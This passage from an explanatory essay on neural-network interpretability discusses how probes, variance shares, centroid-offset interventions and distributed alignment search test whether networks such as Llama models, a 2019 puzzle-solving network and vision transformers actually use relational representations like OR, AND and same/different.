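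The entropy of the signs is 1 bit when they are evenly split across many examples, 0.47 bits when nine in ten are positive, and 0 when all agree. Kobrosly compared true groups of words with scrambled groups, which use the same words but mix up which belong together. In Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, entropy was lower for true groups in relations among three, four, five and six items. The difference ranged from 0.11 to 0.95 bits. It did not grow with model size, and for three-item relations it fell from 0.64 to 0.31 to 0.11 bits as model size increased.

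The results table uses the best layer for each case, but Kobrosly also chose layers on half the prompts and tested them on the other half, and the differences remained positive. A control for position would strengthen the result, because words in a true group presumably stand close together in one statement, while scrambled groups take words from several. Part of the consistent handedness could come from this difference in spacing.

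The steering test used 32 prompts, each containing a grid of YES and NO markers that defines a relation. Kobrosly took a corrupted grid and, at layer 5, moved the hidden states of its markers towards those from the correct grid. Changing how the states were arranged around their centroid restored the correct answer in the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models. Moving only the centroid or adding noise of equal size had almost no effect. Shuffling the correct states among the markers or patching other words either failed or worked far less well.

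These controls show that the right states have to be in the right places, but not that the model uses anything beyond the individual markers. At such an early layer, the state for YES probably still contains mostly the word YES, so restoring the arrangement may amount to correcting the text of the grid. The centroid would then fail because an average of YES and NO states can't specify which cell contains which. A harder test would keep every marker the same and change the relation through other words in the prompt.

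## Whether the network uses the grouping

Several of the language-model studies added a vector to the hidden states and found that the answer changed. This tests whether the network's answer depends on the relation, which plots and probes can't do. A probe tests only whether the relation can be read from the states, and distances and variance shares measure only how much of the states' variation the relation accounts for.

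A network may not use the number that differs most between relations. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first 5 for OR and −5 for AND, and the second 0.1 for OR and −0.1 for AND. The next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 100. A probe could read the relation from either number. The first accounts for 99.96 per cent of the variance, but setting it to zero has no effect on the answer. Setting the second to zero removes the relation from the answer completely.

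### A feature the network has learned but a plot doesn't show

In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks that learned both an easy feature (one input bit) and a hard one (the parity of four others). The output layer reads both from the last hidden layer, so both must be present there.

*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent. With balanced labels, the two centroids for the easy feature are therefore roughly three times as far apart as those for the hard one. The gap was only slightly smaller when the easy feature appeared in one input position instead of the four used in the main runs, so repetition explains little of its dominance.

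A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each. The hard feature appeared on the third component. Each easy feature the team added moved the hard feature down one component, to the sixth when there were four easy features. t-SNE showed the hard feature more clearly at first, but with four easy features it was difficult to see there too.

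Part of the gap comes from learning order, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Without that earlier training, the networks learned the easy feature almost at once, but its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one.

The rest comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network can build the XOR of two bits from OR and AND, or from "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The variance from these intermediate steps is part of the computation but isn't aligned with the final answer. To include it, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all the possible patterns of the four relevant bits. This closed the gap only when they had also trained the network on the hard feature first. Something similar could happen with the XOR relation in the 2019 puzzles. A network might record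 which values two panels share and which they don't, and the distance between relation centroids would miss much of that.

In the 2019 distances, the gap between relations may be wider under LABC partly because the network learned the relations earlier. A network needs the relation from the start under LABC, but can score well without it under normal training.

The imbalance also distorts RSA between networks, which correlates one network's table of distances with another's. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on hard features even looked more like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs than like other networks with the same training as their own. Results were much the same with cosine distance as with Euclidean distance.

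The experiment closest to a comparison of relation and domain used images of three objects. Networks output the colour, texture and shape of one object, and whether the other two matched in each property. At the final pooling stage, where the network summarises the whole image, the single object's properties explained more variance than the matches did. The difference almost disappeared by the layer before the output, so the result depends on which layer is measured.

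However, difficulty doesn't always predict variance. In ResNets trained on single objects, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. Some combinations of training settings also reversed the gap between the easy and hard bits. This makes it hard to correct a variance share for difficulty.

A relation is usually harder to compute than a domain, so we should expect many networks to cluster their hidden states by domain even when they handle the relation perfectly well. Such clusters are therefore not evidence that the relation is missing. Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a relation at every step without any visible clusters or anything a linear probe could read. Such calculations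 are too slow for many practical uses, so the example shows what is possible, not how a trained network is likely to work.

The paper also considers whether "bias" is the right word for these differences in variance, since they can have real effects. In a 2024 test, the team trained new classifiers on a network's hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature. Similarly, domain clusters could lead a later readout to rely on domain even if the relation were just as useful.

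### Relation clusters that come from the images

The 2019 network was an exception to this tendency, because its hidden states differed more between relations than between domains. But the relation clusters might come from visual differences between the images. For example, OR rows may contain more marks than AND rows, and the hidden states may partly reflect the amount of ink.

The construction of the related 2018 dataset supports part of this. For the logical relations, Barrett and colleagues sampled two panels independently and computed the third from them. The third panel therefore never has fewer values than either of the first two under OR, and never has more under AND. If the first panel has a triangle and a circle and the second has a circle and a square, the third has three types of shape under OR, two under XOR and one under AND.

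More values don't always mean more marks. The number of shapes can vary freely when it is irrelevant to the question, so an AND panel could contain five circles. The link between values and marks should be strongest for shape position, where more occupied positions mean more shapes. Hill and colleagues don't explain how they drew the panels, so this is still a hypothesis, but counting dark pixels in the published images could test it.

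Networks detect quantity easily. The best network in the 2018 study correctly answered 80 per cent of questions about the number of shapes, but 26 per cent of questions about their size.

A shortcut based on quantity could work even under LABC. In the invented line-colour question from the account of the 2019 experiment, the OR answer has lines in three greys, the XOR answer in two and the AND answer in one. A network could learn to pick the fullest candidate whenever the source row ends with its fullest panel. It would often get OR right without checking which values recur. Its hidden states would then form relation clusters that affected its answers, but the clusters would represent fullness rather than the relations.

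The 2018 dataset also leaves out some combinations of relation and domain. Progression never applies to line type or shape position, and OR, AND and XOR never apply to the number of shapes. If the 2019 dataset kept these exclusions, five of its 28 combinations would be missing. Relation and domain would then be partly confounded, and differences between domains could inflate the distances between relations.

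### Baselines for the input, the design and the probe

The most direct check is to repeat the analysis on the pixels, calculating variance shares and training probes just as on hidden states. Each panel has 80 × 80 pixels, so the five panels before the candidate give 32,000 numbers per question.

A linear probe on pixels can only add up weighted brightness values, so if it can distinguish OR from AND, it is probably using something like the amount of ink in each panel. If it can also do so in a domain left out of its training, then good cross-condition generalisation in the hidden states wouldn't show that the network had an abstract code for the relation. A further check is to recalculate the distances using only OR and AND questions whose source panels contain equal amounts of ink.

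Earlier layers provide another baseline. The convolutional part of the 2019 network processes each panel separately, so its output for one panel can't contain a comparison between panels. Joining its outputs for all five panels gives the information that the recurrent part received. If the relations are already as distinct in the joined outputs as in the hidden state, the recurrent part may have preserved the grouping rather than created it.

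An untrained network of the same design shows how much structure exists before learning. In Lampinen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a linear probe decoded the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. A similar score after training would therefore not be evidence of learning. Nor would it suggest that the network ignores the feature, since the trained networks reported it correctly.

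Probes need their own baseline because a flexible probe can learn almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For the puzzles, each combination of relation and domain would get a random label, such as A for progression in size and B for OR in size. The probe would train on some questions from every combination and label new questions from the same combinations. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 98 per cent on the relation labels and 96 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 2 points, so it may have learned the label for each combination separately.

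All questions with the same combination must share one random label. If each question had its own, the probe could learn nothing that applied to new questions, and it would score at chance on them even if it had enough capacity to learn every combination.

### Removing or replacing a relation

None of these baselines shows whether the network's answer depends on the relation. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state. In the 2019 network, the natural state to change is the one after the network has read the five panels and before it reads the candidate.

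To remove the difference between OR and AND, the researcher first calculates the two centroids from other questions and scales the step between them to length 1, which gives a direction u. If c is the midpoint between the centroids, the edited state is

x′ = x − [(x − c)·u] u

This moves the state to the midpoint between the two centroids along u and leaves its components perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, if the centroids are (3, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), the state (2.5, 0.4, 7) becomes (1, 0.4, 7). Four relation centroids can differ along three independent directions, so removing the relation completely means doing this for all three.

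The network then scores all four candidates from the edited state. If it depends on these directions, its accuracy on contrasting questions should fall towards the 32 per cent achieved by the networks that were never given the source row.

Removing the relation directions may lower accuracy only because almost any damage does. Removing the same number of other directions, with a similar share of the variance, would show how much of the fall is due to general damage. If the code for relation flips between domains, the average direction misses it, and removing that direction may not lower accuracy even if the network uses relation. Training a new probe on the edited states would show whether the relation is still readable.

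Replacement is a sharper test because it predicts a particular new answer. To replace OR with AND, the researcher adds the offset between their centroids:

x′ = x + m(AND) − m(OR)

In the invented question about greys 2 and 4 followed by 4 and 6, the network should switch its answer from the panel with greys 2, 4 and 6 to the panel with only grey 4. LABC's wrong answers help distinguish a successful replacement from general damage. A successful replacement would send most errors to the AND answer, while general damage would tend to spread them over all three wrong answers.

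Measuring an offset in one domain and adding it in another also tests whether the network uses a shared code. The table gives the predictions for a question in which both rows are about line colour.

| Vector added to the state | Answer depends on a shared code | Answer depends on a separate code for each domain | Relation is readable but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-to-AND offset from line colour | AND answer | AND answer | no change |
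| OR-to-AND offset from shape size | AND answer | no consistent switch | no change |
| Random vector of the same length | no consistent switch | no consistent switch | no consistent switch |

Nobody seems to have published this test for the 2019 network, but Lampinen and colleagues ran a simpler version in 2024. They subtracted the average hidden state without a feature from the average with it, then added multiples of the difference to the network's hidden states or subtracted them. They could flip the network's answer about the easy feature for every test item without changing any answer about the hard one. They could also flip answers about the hard feature without changing those about the easy one, except when the changes to the hidden states were extremely large.

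Flipping the hard feature took smaller changes because its two groups of states were closer together. The hard feature controlled its own output completely, even with only about a twentieth of the variance. But the team made these changes just before the output layer, where a readable feature is most likely to affect the answer, so changing an earlier layer would be a harder test.

The concept vectors in language models passed a related test when vectors from one prompt format changed the answers in another.

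### Same and different in vision transformers

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tested whether a relation that a probe can read also affects the model's answer. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They mostly analyzed a model that had learned to match images with captions, through a method called CLIP, before they trained it on two tasks.

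In the first task, the model saw two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and reported whether they matched in both shape and colour. In the second, it saw two pairs of objects and reported whether both pairs had the same relation. For example, two red squares have the same relation as two blue circles, but not as a circle and a star. The second task requires the model to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. The CLIP model scored at least 97 per cent on new images in both tasks.

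In the first half of the model, attention heads mostly moved information within an object. Around the middle, they began to connect the two objects in a pair, and in the second task they then connected the pairs to each other.

The team first looked for separate codes for shape and colour. They used distributed alignment search to train a rotation of the hidden states and a selection of the rotated coordinates, so that swapping the selected coordinates between two images would change the answer as if only the colour, or only the shape, had changed. This worked in the early layers, but from layer 5 onwards the swaps did no better than chance. By then the model had presumably compared the objects.

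They also replaced the shape or colour codes of both objects with new vectors. A fully abstract comparison would treat any two identical vectors as the same. The model performed well with sums of familiar codes and fairly well with blends of two, but failed with random vectors. It had therefore learned more than a list of objects, but its comparison still needed codes similar to familiar ones.

In the most relevant experiment, which used the second task, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to classify pairs as same or different. For pairs that were the same, they then added the probe's direction for "different" to the states of the pair's patches. If the model used that direction, it should treat the pair as different and change its final answer.

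The probe was almost perfectly accurate from about layer 5 to the end of the model. Adding the direction reliably changed the answer at layer 5 but had much less effect in deeper layers, even though the relation was still readable there. One likely reason is that the information had moved elsewhere, since after layer 6 the objects' patches attended mostly to background patches. A researcher who looked only at a late layer could therefore find perfectly separated relations in states that no longer had much effect on the answer.

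As a control, the team added the "same" direction to pairs that were already the same, and the "different" direction to pairs that were already different. The answers hardly changed, which makes it less likely that adding any vector of that size would flip them. However, moving a hidden state further into its correct category is a mild disturbance, and adding a random direction of equal length is a stricter comparison.

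The layer-5 result is good evidence that one direction affects the judgement for pairs with many different shapes and colours. This is stronger evidence for a shared code for a relation than clusters alone can provide. But the probe was trained on the same range of shapes and colours as the test images, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction carries over to unfamiliar content. The DINOv2 model gave similar results, but the other pretrained models did not.

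Lepori and colleagues also trained models from scratch with two extra objectives. The first trained the model to encode shape and colour separately, and the second trained it to attend within objects first and between them later. On the second task, accuracy was 50 per cent with neither objective, at most 54 per cent with one and 94 per cent with both. With both, accuracy on new combinations of shape and colour reached 77 per cent. As with the earlier attempt to train parallel geometry, some of the benefit may come from the extra information that the first objective provides about each object's shape and colour.

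### Pathways the network doesn't normally use

Even a successful replacement can be misleading. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that distributed alignment search can find directions that change the answer even though the network doesn't normally rely on them. Wu and colleagues disputed this the following year. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge the debate and say they followed recommended practice by applying the method to the main stream of hidden states that runs through all the layers.

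For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for OR and −1 for AND, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in normal use, but a negative value would make later layers produce the AND answer. The state is therefore (1, 0) for OR and (−1, 0) for AND. Neither number normally affects the answer, and the network gets its information about the relation from somewhere else.

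Suppose a search selects the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. Replacing an OR state's position along this diagonal with an AND state's position changes the OR state from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second number is now negative, so the network gives the AND answer. This happens because the diagonal combines the first number, which the network ignores, with the second, which drives a normally inactive pathway. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network stores the relation along the diagonal.

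Replacing each number separately exposes the mistake. Replacing only the first gives (−1, 0), a change that later layers ignore, and replacing only the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both states. Comparing edited states with naturally occurring ones also helps, because (0, −1) resembles none of them.

Offsets between centroids are less vulnerable to this problem. In the example, the offset from OR to AND is (−2, 0), and adding it correctly has no effect. A direction found by a search or a probe may not match the actual difference between the groups. Lepori and colleagues' layer-5 test used a probe's direction, so it avoids the specific objection to distributed alignment search, but repeating it with centroid offsets would make the result more reliable.

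A strong intervention can also hide part of what the network normally does. Lampinen and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that changing one feature may overwhelm the others that contribute to the answer, so that the changed feature looks like the only cause. Suppose the 2019 network identifies OR partly by how full the panels are and partly by which values recur. A large enough push along the fullness direction might produce the AND answer every time, and we would miss that the network also uses recurring values. Smaller pushes would help, as would questions where the two methods give different answers.
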